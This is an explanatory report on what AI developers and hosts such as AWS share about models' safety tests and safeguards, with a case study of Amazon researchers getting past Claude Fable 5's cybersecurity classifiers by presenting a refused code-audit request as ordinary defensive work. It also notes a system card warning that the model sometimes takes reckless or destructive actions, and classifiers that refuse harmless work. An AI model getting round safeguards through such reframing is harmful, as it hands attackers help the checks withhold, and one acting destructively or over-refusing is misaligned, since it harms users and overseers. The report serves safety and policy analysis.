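# What AI developers and hosting platforms tell each other before a model is deployed

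## Developers, hosting platforms and what each can see

An AI developer trains a model and decides on its release, but a different company, called a host, very often provides it to customers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, sells models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers through Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft has a similar service in Microsoft Foundry, and Google has one in Google Cloud. In managed hosting, the host runs the model on its own machines and customers send their requests to the host. Open-weight repositories, of which Hugging Face is the best known, are another kind of host. They let people download a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that define the model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking the developer or the repository's operator.

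When a developer sells a model through a hosting platform, the two companies know different things about it. The developer knows how it trained the model, what the model did in tests for dangerous capabilities and where the model's defences are weak. The host may know who the customers are and what they ask for. Each could prevent misuse more easily with the other's information, but selling through a host does not by itself give either company that information. How much each can see depends heavily on how the customer accesses the model.

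### Three routes to one model

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is a useful example because customers can reach it in several ways. The simplest is Anthropic's own service, which consists of the Claude apps and an interface that lets other companies' software send requests. In this service, Anthropic runs the model, signs up the customer and stores the conversation. On launch day, AWS (2026) offered two more routes, Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. Their names are easy to confuse, but the difference between them is important here.

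On Bedrock, AWS runs the model. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team owns a separate account for each developer in each region where the service operates. After the developer delivers a model, Bedrock copies the developer's software into that account, and the developer cannot access the account afterwards. Anthropic therefore cannot see Bedrock's logs or Bedrock customers' prompts and answers. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* likewise says that Anthropic's staff cannot access the machines that answer the requests.

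Anthropic runs Claude Platform on AWS, which AWS (2026) made generally available in May 2026, while AWS checks logins and bills customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, a new customer signs up in the AWS console and then tells Anthropic its organisation's name, type, country and intended use, so both companies know who it is. For workspaces created since 18 September 2026, Anthropic runs the model and stores prompts on AWS infrastructure; for older ones it might do so elsewhere. Who operates the machines is therefore a much better guide to who can read what is on them than who owns them.

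Anthropic and AWS describe data handling on this route slightly differently. Anthropic names itself as the processor of prompts and outputs and says AWS handles billing and identity records. AWS's comparison of the two services lists both companies as data processors without specifying which data each one processes. AWS is probably referring to its handling of billing and identity records, since it also tells customers that their data leaves the AWS security boundary.

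On Google Cloud, too, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* distinguishes a version of Claude managed by Anthropic from one managed by Google. Customers therefore can't tell who can see their prompts just from which cloud company bills them.

Users cannot download Fable 5, but they can download open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published. AWS also offers gpt-oss-120b on Bedrock, under an arrangement that resembles any other managed hosting. If a user instead downloads the model from a repository and runs it at home or in a rented data centre, neither OpenAI nor the repository can see how it is used.

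The table below compares the routes. In it, a "classifier" is a separate program that labels requests or outputs as harmful or harmless. The entries on stored prompts give the default for Fable 5.

| Route | Who holds the weights | Who runs the classifiers | Who knows the customer's identity | Who stores the prompts | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, for at least 30 days | Anthropic |
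| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic, on AWS hardware for newer workspaces | Anthropic | Anthropic and AWS | Anthropic, for at least 30 days | Anthropic; AWS controls the login |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS, in accounts that Anthropic cannot enter; Anthropic keeps its original | AWS, using classifiers from Anthropic | AWS | AWS, for up to 30 days | AWS |
| Open-weight repository | The repository and everyone who has downloaded a copy | Whoever runs the copy, if they choose to | The repository may know who downloaded; only the operator of a copy can know its users | Whoever runs the copy, if they choose to | The repository can remove the file; nobody can recall the copies |

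Some of these entries are less clear-cut than they look in a table, including the one for the classifiers on Bedrock. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the model's page in the Bedrock manual, presents the classifiers as part of the model. AWS must be running them, since Anthropic cannot access the machines, but Anthropic writes them and decides when to change them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* records an update to the biology classifier on 6 August 2026 that reached Anthropic's own apps and interface first. Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry were due to follow, as was Claude Platform on AWS, even though Anthropic operates it. For some time, then, the same question could go through an older or a newer classifier depending on where the user sent it.

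Anthropic can sometimes learn who a Bedrock customer is. A customer can raise its quota to 5 million input tokens (word fragments) a minute without further approval from Anthropic, which implies that Anthropic has some role in approving higher quotas and presumably learns who is asking. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS also consults the developer when a customer asks for an exemption from data storage. These are exceptions for large or unusual accounts, and Anthropic learns nothing about ordinary customers from Bedrock's logs.

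AWS can suspend a customer's access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the terms or doesn't answer questions sent to the account's email address, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Anthropic may have contractual rights to demand a suspension, but it has no access to the accounts, so AWS would have to carry it out.

Open weights leave developers without logs and also make safeguards easier to remove. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of overseeing models in use and found that fine-tuning (further training by whoever holds the weights) removes the protections inside a model. Controls that a platform applies from outside can survive fine-tuning. A copy downloaded to private hardware has no platform to apply those controls, so its user can remove the developer's safeguards at any time.

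### Safety tests and safeguards

A safety evaluation tests what dangerous things a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. A safeguard is any measure that prevents or detects misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, checking who an account belongs to, or running a classifier.

Fable 5's classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files and web search results. If a classifier blocks a request on Bedrock, the customer's software receives a normal reply marked as a refusal, with a category such as cybersecurity or biology. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes by default to a less capable Claude model, which may answer it, but Bedrock customers have to build that step themselves. AWS warns customers that refusals are materially more frequent than with earlier Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that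 harmless work can trigger the classifiers. A jailbreak is a method of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block.

Evaluators can test a model before or after the developer adds safeguards. Pre-mitigation results show what help a user could get if the safeguards failed or somebody removed them, while post-mitigation results show what a user gets in normal use. Anthropic sells two models that differ in roughly this way. AWS describes Claude Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 without the safety classifiers, and only a small group of customers may use it. The match is not exact, because Mythos 5 may keep other safeguards, such as a trained tendency to refuse. A host would want both kinds of result because a low score for harmful help from Fable 5 could mean that the model has little knowledge of use to an attacker, or that it has a great deal and the classifiers caught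 the questions. In the latter case, the score will stay low only if the classifiers keep catching them.

A private evaluation result is one that the party which ran the test has not published. Both developers and hosts can have them.

Zero data retention is an arrangement under which nobody stores prompts and outputs after the model has answered. AWS's definition for Bedrock also rules out passing them to the developer. Classifiers still read each request as it comes in and can block it. But the lack of a stored record makes safety work harder because, as Anthropic's *Covered Models* points out, some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. For example, forty questions about a piece of network software from the same account would look suspicious, even though any one of them might look innocent.

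Anthropic applies extra rules on retention, review and access to certain Claude models because of their capabilities, and calls these models Covered Models. The current list began with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and includes their successors up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic added on 9 November 2026. The rules apply on every platform that offers these models, though some business customers have temporary exemptions from storage. The company that carries out the rules can vary. On Bedrock, AWS stores and reviews the prompts, and Anthropic does not receive them.

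### Who tells whom, and when

A model's developer and its host can share information about the model with each other, and either can share it with a public authority.

The developer can give the host its evaluation results, the model's known weaknesses, and its conditions for supplying the model. For example, Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to Fable 5, so AWS rejects a Bedrock customer's requests to the model until the customer has agreed to review by AWS or has an exemption. The host can give the developer its own test results, the accounts it has flagged for abuse, and other usage data, such as prompts, outputs and account details.

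Public authorities can receive information about models or customers. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, each tried to find weaknesses in several versions of its classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. This gave them information about a model before launch. Hosts also have reporting channels, though the familiar ones concern customers. If Bedrock detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, AWS may report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, or to a relevant authority.

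The timing of this information matters as much as its content, because before launch a host can still refuse a model, delay it, ask for another test or add its own safeguards. AWS can slow a release because it sets access criteria for each Claude model on Bedrock. When Fable 5 went on sale, AWS opened it to accounts gradually, based partly on how much they already used Bedrock, and began with two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm. The reason may have been safety concerns or a shortage of machines, but a host can limit access in this way for either.

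Refusing to host a model is harder after launch, because customers build products on it and expect it to stay. Fable 5.1 arrived on Bedrock on 1 September 2026, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* says that AWS will not retire the model before 1 September 2027. AWS can still suspend individual accounts, and it would presumably withdraw a model in an emergency, but if a warning came in October, AWS would already be committed to offering the model for nearly another year. Timing matters even more for an open-weight repository, because a refusal has its full effect only if it comes before the weights are published.

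AWS's opportunity to examine a Claude model before launch also differs between its two routes. New Claude features reach Bedrock on Bedrock's own release schedule, after AWS has integrated them. Anthropic says that new models typically appear on Claude Platform on AWS the same day as on its own service, and that most features need no separate integration. AWS excludes Claude Platform on AWS from its standard compliance programmes and audits and tells customers to do their own checks. If AWS examines Claude models before its customers use them, it most likely does so on Bedrock.

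The two companies agree before launch on what usage data the host will keep and who may read it. Customers who have signed up on one set of terms will resent a change. What either company learns from one model's users can also inform the release of the next, which may follow soon after, as when Fable 5.1 came out less than three months after Fable 5.

### Hosts as investors and rivals

Some hosts also have other roles, which complicates these relationships. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map about 9,700 organisations, and they note that companies in the map frequently hold several roles at once. For example, Amazon's cloud division supplies computing to AI developers, and Amazon is also one of the 36 model developers with which the researchers began their search. They also warn that investment brings financial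 dependence and possible conflicts of interest.

Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic since 2023, so it stands to gain from Claude both as a seller and as a shareholder. The investment gives Amazon a reason to care whether Anthropic's safeguards work, because a scandal would reduce the value of its shares. Delaying a model on safety grounds would also cost Amazon more than it would cost a host with no shares.

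A hosting platform can also be a developer's competitor. Google Cloud, for example, sells Fable 5 while Google trains and sells its own Gemini models. A developer that gives such a host its unpublished test results shows a competitor what its model can do and where it fails, and a host that passes usage data back shows a competitor what its customers want. Anthropic takes this kind of competition seriously. Fable 5's classifiers decline requests for help with developing competing AI models, which Anthropic restricts in its commercial terms. Yet on Bedrock the model is held in accounts belonging to Amazon, which also develops models. Contracts presumably govern these arrangements, but the map by Cen and colleagues is of limited help in studying them because public documents leave out private deals.

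## What the developer tells the host about safety tests

A host considering a new model has to decide whether to offer it, to which customers, with which features and with how much monitoring. The developer's safety evaluations are relevant to all of these decisions, but a single score or a statement that the model passed isn't enough to make any of them. The host also needs to know what the developer tested, how hard the testers tried and which safeguards were running at the time.

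### What a host needs to know

The most basic thing the developer tells the host is exactly which version of the model it tested. Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, at many points during training, and later training can change what the model knows and what it refuses. If the files the host receives differ from the tested snapshot, the host has to decide whether the test results still apply or whether to ask for new tests before accepting the model.

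Pre-mitigation results inform decisions about how heavily to guard the weights and whether to let customers fine-tune the model. Post-mitigation results help the host decide whether to open the model to everyone or only to customers it has vetted, and how much monitoring of its own to add.

Both kinds of result depend on elicitation, the work testers do to draw out everything a model can do. A tester who asks a question once will often see less than one who gives the model tools, examples and several attempts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, required testers to assume that attackers might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, and therefore to test it without safety mechanisms. They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from fine-tuning, expert prompting and extra software around the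 model. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its earlier tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. A host that knows how much effort went into a test can decide how much margin for error to leave, or whether to repeat the test itself.

Knowing how a model fails helps the host decide what to warn customers about and which uses to watch. A model that sometimes deletes files to finish a task might be acceptable in a chat app but not in a service that gives it control of a customer's servers.

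The host also needs a list of the safeguards the developer assumed when it judged the model safe, and some idea of what happens without each one, because hosts do change safeguards. They may replace a classifier with their own, exempt a customer from data storage or add a fine-tuning service. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, give an example from Google. The company had published dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on, but its cloud service let customers fine-tune the model on any data, which made the safeguards trivial to remove. The published results therefore did not cover a version of the model that customers could easily make.

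### Why either result misleads alone

Suppose that testers put the same 100 harmful requests to three models and count the answers that would really help an attacker.

| Model | Helpful answers without safeguards | Helpful answers with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 4 |
| C | 80 | 40 |

A host that sees only the post-mitigation results cannot tell A from B, although an attacker who gets past all the safeguards would receive 80 helpful answers from A and only 10 from B. If the host sees only the pre-mitigation results, it cannot tell A from C, even though C's safeguards let through half of the helpful answers. With both columns, the host can see that A needs well-guarded weights and reliable classifiers, that B is the least worrying, and that C is not ready for launch.

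Even both columns together don't show how much each safeguard contributes, which a host needs to know. Suppose refusal training brings A down from 80 helpful answers to 30, and the developer's classifier brings it down to 4. The developer's published 4 would not apply to a host that drops the classifier, where the number would be 30, or to one that substitutes a classifier that catches only half of what gets past the training, where it would be 15.

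Bowen and colleagues use the same two measurements to sort models for release. They consider a model that has no dangerous capabilities and refuses reliably likely to be safe even to release for download. If a model has no dangerous capabilities but refuses weakly, their concern is mainly about its successors. They think a model with dangerous capabilities and strong refusals may be suitable for managed hosting, but its developer should not release the weights and should allow fine-tuning only behind highly reliable safeguards. If a model has dangerous capabilities and weak refusals, they would not allow deployment until the safeguards improve.

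They tried this on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's dangerous knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough that the models almost never refused them. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open requests that an attacker might make, kept the 39 that a filter marked as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70 to 75% on knowledge, compared with 55% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while o1 and the other two complied with 10 to 15%. A knowledge test alone would have put o1 and GPT-4o in the same category.

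This is weak evidence about those four models. With 39 requests, a rate of 10 to 15% means four to six answers. The verdicts also depend on the thresholds. If 60% on the knowledge test is too high, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, but if 80% is acceptable, all four models might be suitable. In a later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call their thresholds arbitrary and say they serve only as a demonstration.

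Bowen and colleagues say that evaluations should help companies prepare for the worst case and for more capable models. This is a reason to test both whether a model can help to build a weapon and whether it refuses, though some people would say that either inability or consistent refusal is enough to show that it is safe. The case for testing both is stronger when a host is involved, because reliable refusals depend partly on classifiers and monitoring that the host operates. The host therefore has to know what it would be responsible for if they failed.

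### Three gaps in what companies disclosed

Bowen and colleagues also reviewed what leading developers had published. They found that companies rarely tested models both before and after adding safeguards, used no standard methods, and often reported results too vaguely to guide policy.

OpenAI had the best reporting, because its documentation for o1 compared the versions with and without safeguards in detail. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models but did not report how often they still refused, or give results for the versions with safeguards. Meta said some cybersecurity tests were run "without guardrails", although the models still refused some requests. Google wrote that Gemini 1.5 refused more often than earlier models but gave no rates. Outside testers could not supply the missing information, because they mostly had access only to the versions with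 safeguards.

All of this concerns models from 2024 and early 2025. The documents for Claude Fable 5 show that at least one developer now publishes much more, but much of it does not appear on the host's page.

### Fable 5 in its system card and on AWS's page

In a system card, a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long. AWS's page for Fable 5 in the Bedrock manual is a short technical reference with model identifiers, regions and sample code, but no evaluation results. The manual is for customers, so it would not show what Anthropic gave AWS in private.

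Anthropic says that its results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise, and that it notes whether it tested Fable 5 or Mythos 5. But for several of the chemical and biological tests, including the trials with human experts, the testers used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot without the safeguards that make Claude refuse harmful requests. Anthropic did not directly compare this snapshot with the final model, but expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous abilities. The snapshot still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, which Anthropic thinks did not significantly affect its conclusions.

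The pre-mitigation results are far more detailed than those that Bowen and colleagues found for earlier models. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates each teamed up with an expert in using language models and worked with Mythos 5 for 16 hours. They planned how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease, a harmless stand-in for research on novel weapons. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outperformed all three teams with one. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of the company's threshold for novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models. It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

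Fable 5's low scores for harmful help would be a poor guide to how well AWS should protect its copy, because that copy has the same weights as Mythos 5, and a thief who took them would not have to defeat the classifiers. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state attacker who made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting at the model's biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

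Anthropic reports that, with mitigations in place, Fable 5 performs about as well in cybersecurity as the older Claude Opus 4.8, because classifiers detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. Bedrock blocks these requests by default instead, which is probably safer, but it means the score doesn't describe the model as Bedrock hosts it. The UK AI Security Institute, bug bounty participants and Anthropic's own staff all tested the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic concludes that breaking them is extremely difficult but not impossible.

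Some of the known failures also depend on the platform. Anthropic found that the new model responded worse than its predecessors in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It says it largely fixed this by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, the standing instructions that its own app gives the model. A company that builds a counselling app on Bedrock writes its own system prompt, so it does not get this fix automatically. Either AWS or the customer has to know about the problem and deal with it. The card also warns that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, which matters more to customers who let it operate their software.

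AWS's page mentions safeguard classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic also lists classifiers for chemistry, frontier AI development and distillation (training a new model on another model's answers). Anthropic's case for releasing the model also relies on access controls for exempted customers, threat intelligence, a rapid response to new jailbreaks and protection against theft. AWS must carry out some of this work on Bedrock, but its page does not explain who investigates a new jailbreak or how quickly AWS has to install a fix.

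Anthropic has also changed the card since launch. On 11 June 2026, two days after publication, it rewrote the description of the safeguard on frontier AI development because the safeguard now worked differently. On 25 June it corrected the summary, which had rated the risk from misaligned behaviour "low" instead of "very low". A host that kept only the launch-day version would soon have had an inaccurate description of the safeguard, so hosts need continuing corrections after launch as well as a document before it.

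The table below sorts each item by who can see it. The entries for contracts are things Anthropic could reasonably give AWS, but whether it does is private.

| What the host needs | Public | Could pass under contract | Hidden from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Which configuration or snapshot each test used | A record that matches the delivered files to the tested snapshot | Whether AWS checks the match |
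| Pre-mitigation results | Results for Mythos 5 and the helpful-only snapshot | Full scores and transcripts | Whether AWS sees more than the public does |
| Post-mitigation results | Results for Fable 5 and for attacks on its safeguards | Results for Fable 5 as Bedrock runs it | How often the classifiers fail on Bedrock |
| Elicitation effort | Team sizes, hours and tools for several trials | Prompts and testing software | Whether AWS considers the effort sufficient |
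| Known failures | General descriptions, such as reckless actions | Working jailbreaks and the dates of fixes | Which failures remain open |
| Safeguards assumed | Topics of the classifiers and what happens after a block | Division of duties and deadlines for fixes | Whether both companies meet them |
| Effect of removing a safeguard | Comparisons between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Tests with AWS's own filters | Whether anybody has run such tests |

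A few facts don't fit neatly into these columns. *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. AWS presumably still knows the model's approximate size, since it has to supply enough machines to run it.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and, in its launch announcement, reasons that Fable 5 will behave about as well because both are the same underlying model. This is a sensible inference about the model's own tendencies, but a host can learn little from it about a service that sends some requests to a different model or blocks them with a filter. The same limit applies to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as another pair of configurations with different safeguards.

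### Promises about partners' platforms

Several large developers have published safety frameworks that describe how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. If a framework required the developer's safeguards to work on a host's platform, the developer would have a reason to tell the host what it needs to know.

Anthropic's policy used to contain such a requirement. Under version 2.2, in force from May 2025, a model that reached certain dangerous capabilities had to meet stricter deployment and security standards, called ASL-3. Both standards ended with a clause that required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the criteria even on a partner's platform with different safeguards. The deployment criteria included tests by skilled attackers, rapid fixes for jailbreaks and continuing monitoring. Anthropic had already listed consistency across platforms as a subject that needed more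 research in its October 2024 plans for these safeguards.

The clause required Anthropic to write a document but not to show it to the host, and it could not bind the host. Still, it was a specific promise, and an auditor could have asked to see the document.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer contains the clause. Anthropic most likely removed it in the complete rewrite of February 2026, since the change notes for later versions describe other amendments. A senior official still reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. Anthropic also says that it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its "product surfaces" will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. A Claude model on Bedrock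 is arguably a product surface, but the policy includes no specific promise that the safeguards will work there. Anthropic may still be doing the same work, but it no longer makes a commitment that outsiders could check.

Other frameworks may not give hosts much more to rely on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic's framework, since rewritten, scored highest at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps like pausing development, which made it hard to predict what they would do. The scores measure written commitments, and a company could behave better or worse than its commitments,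 but a host with only the framework to go on would have little basis for planning.

### When the model card is all there is

On an open-weight repository, the developer may disclose only what is in the model card, a document that describes the model, how to use it and, sometimes, how it performed in tests. The repository's operator does not run a service of its own where it could correct an omission, and its main decision is whether to publish the files.

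Pre-mitigation results are especially important for downloaded models, because their safeguards are easy to remove. Bowen and colleagues showed that versions of Meta's Llama 3 models fine-tuned to help with any request refused far less often but kept their score on the multiple-choice chemistry questions. An operator could have learned almost nothing about these copies from a good refusal rate on the original model card. Anthropic similarly warned in version 2.2 of its policy that a model might be unable to pass the required attack tests if its developer released the weights.

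The open-weight developers in the FAR.AI survey nevertheless disclosed less than the others. According to Bowen and colleagues, Meta claimed to have tested whether Llama 3.1 could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but published only one sentence on the outcome, saying that it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do. Readers could not tell whether Meta had tested the model before or after adding safeguards. Alibaba published only basic tests of Qwen-2.5 with safeguards in place, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for R1. These three prominent developers do not represent everything on a repository, and their practice may have changed with newer models. Still, an operator could learn little from these disclosures, even though many people were likely to use the models.

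Someone can also download a model, fine-tune it and upload the result with the original model card attached. Even if the card was accurate for the original model, the operator would need new tests to know whether it is accurate for the fine-tuned one.

### Arguments for keeping details back

Developers have reasonable grounds not to tell hosts everything. A precise account of a jailbreak also shows readers how to use it, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Producing the evidence also carries some risk. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that a developer that builds a helpful-only model for testing creates a target for thieves, though they think strict access rules can deal with this.

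Developers also worry about trade secrets, particularly when the host is a competitor, because detailed results can hint at how a developer trains its models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy allows it to remove material from its published risk reports for reasons that include intellectual property, contracts with third parties and public safety. A company may also cite any of these reasons to avoid sharing bad news.

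Another objection is that test results would not help the host because they do not transfer from the developer's setting to the host's. The earlier examples of the system prompt and the switch to Opus 4.8 partly support this. Test results can also look more reassuring than they should. If a jailbreak has a 4% chance of working on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries twenty times has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. Bowen and colleagues accept that evaluations give only a lower bound on risk, since testers can never be sure they have found the best attack or drawn out everything the model can do.

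The usual reply to worries about leaks and trade secrets is tiered access, in which different recipients get different amounts of detail. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. The paper is about models that developers use inside their own companies, but it answers much the same objections. It also gives an example of what outsiders can contribute. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Bowen and colleagues propose that companies send full methods and results to government AI safety institutes, which would write summaries for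 the public.

Hosts don't fit easily into these tiers, because they are neither members of the public nor disinterested reviewers. Anthropic plans to give outside reviewers nearly unredacted risk reports, but version 3.4 of its policy bars organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic from reviewing them. Amazon's shareholding would therefore rule it out, although AWS runs the model and has a practical use for the information.

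A separate tier for hosts could be narrower. To run Fable 5 safely, AWS needs to know which snapshot it has, how the model performs with and without safeguards, which kinds of attack still work and which tasks Anthropic expects AWS to carry out. It does not need Anthropic's training methods or the text of most jailbreaks. Test results may not transfer to the host's platform, which is a reason to tell the host more about the test conditions, so that it can repeat a few tests there before launch and see whether the results change.

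## When the host tests the model itself

A host that runs its own tests may find a problem the developer's testers missed. It then has to decide whom to tell and what to do about its own service. Amazon faced these decisions in June 2026, after its researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Within days, the US government restricted the model and Anthropic withdrew it from every customer.

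### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had by then spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic expected people to find narrower ones and planned to catch them by monitoring use. A source close to the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that the government did not object.

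Amazon's researchers tested the new model that same week. The most detailed public description of their work comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the researchers' report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave several Claude models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to examine the code for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the task as ordinary defensive work.

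On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*, citing two sources familiar with Amazon, that Jassy mentioned the finding and that the officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. According to Axios, Amazon called administration officials that night to share a report on the jailbreak, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

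Accounts of Friday, 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company was told on a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a national-security threat, with no further details. The export-control directive, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. AWS presumably had to carry out the shutdown on Bedrock.

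Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended by Tuesday, 16 June, with the controls still in place. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon later announced that Fable 5 was back on Bedrock.

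### What Amazon tested and whom it told

Amazon has said little about its part in this. A spokesperson told GeekWire that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details of those discussions. Much of the rest of the account comes from unnamed people connected with Amazon, Anthropic or the administration, all of whom had an interest in how the story was told.

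It is unknown whether Amazon tested Fable 5 before launch. Amazon had early access to Mythos, a closely related model, through Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that since April had let selected organisations use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own software. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS's chief information security officer, Amy Herzog, writes that AWS has worked closely with Anthropic and other Glasswing partners to refine the guardrails for this class of model. She gives no dates and mentions no test of Fable 5 before 9 June. She wrote as the model was about to return, so some of that work may have followed the dispute. Amazon may also have been one of the private organisations that attacked the safeguards before launch, but Anthropic doesn't name them.

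According to Herrera and Nolan, the researchers were testing the newly released model. If that is right, they found the bypass in the roughly two days between the launch and Jassy's calls.

It is also unknown when Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon notified Anthropic promptly, before Jassy's call. But three days earlier, also in *Fortune*, Kahn (2026) had written in *Fix this code* that it was unclear when Amazon first made contact or why it had decided to test the safeguards. Anthropic's two statements don't give a date either. Moussouris describes receiving the report privately from Anthropic before anyone expected export controls, so Anthropic very likely had it before the directive arrived on Friday afternoon. Her account doesn't show whether Anthropic had it before Jassy spoke to the White House on Thursday, which matters more for judging Amazon's conduct.

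Reports of what Amazon told the government are more consistent. According to a *Wall Street Journal* extract in Slashdot's *Amazon CEO's Talks with U.S. Officials Triggered Crackdown on Anthropic Models*, Jassy told officials that researchers had used a series of prompts to get information from Fable 5 that was supposed to be off limits and could aid cyberattacks. Herrera and Nolan add that he told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the most advanced models, including those from other developers, which would mean officials acted on only part of his warning.

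Officials probably also received Amazon's written findings, as Axios reports, but did not pass them to Anthropic. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the directive.

No public account establishes that Amazon asked for the model's withdrawal, and Herrera and Nolan say it is unclear whether Jassy expected export controls. Amazon's warning seems to have triggered the decision, but it may have had such a large effect because some officials already wanted to act. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because Anthropic had widened access to Mythos.

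### How serious was the finding?

Anthropic called the finding narrow. On the day of the directive, it said it had seen the technique used to identify a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later reported that, in tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

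Officials treated the finding as a national-security matter despite Anthropic's comparison with other models. One told Axios that the administration did not consider other models a national-security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, it matters little that a weaker model can find the same easy flaws. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so a bypass that works on easy flaws might also work on difficult ones that only a Mythos-class model can find.

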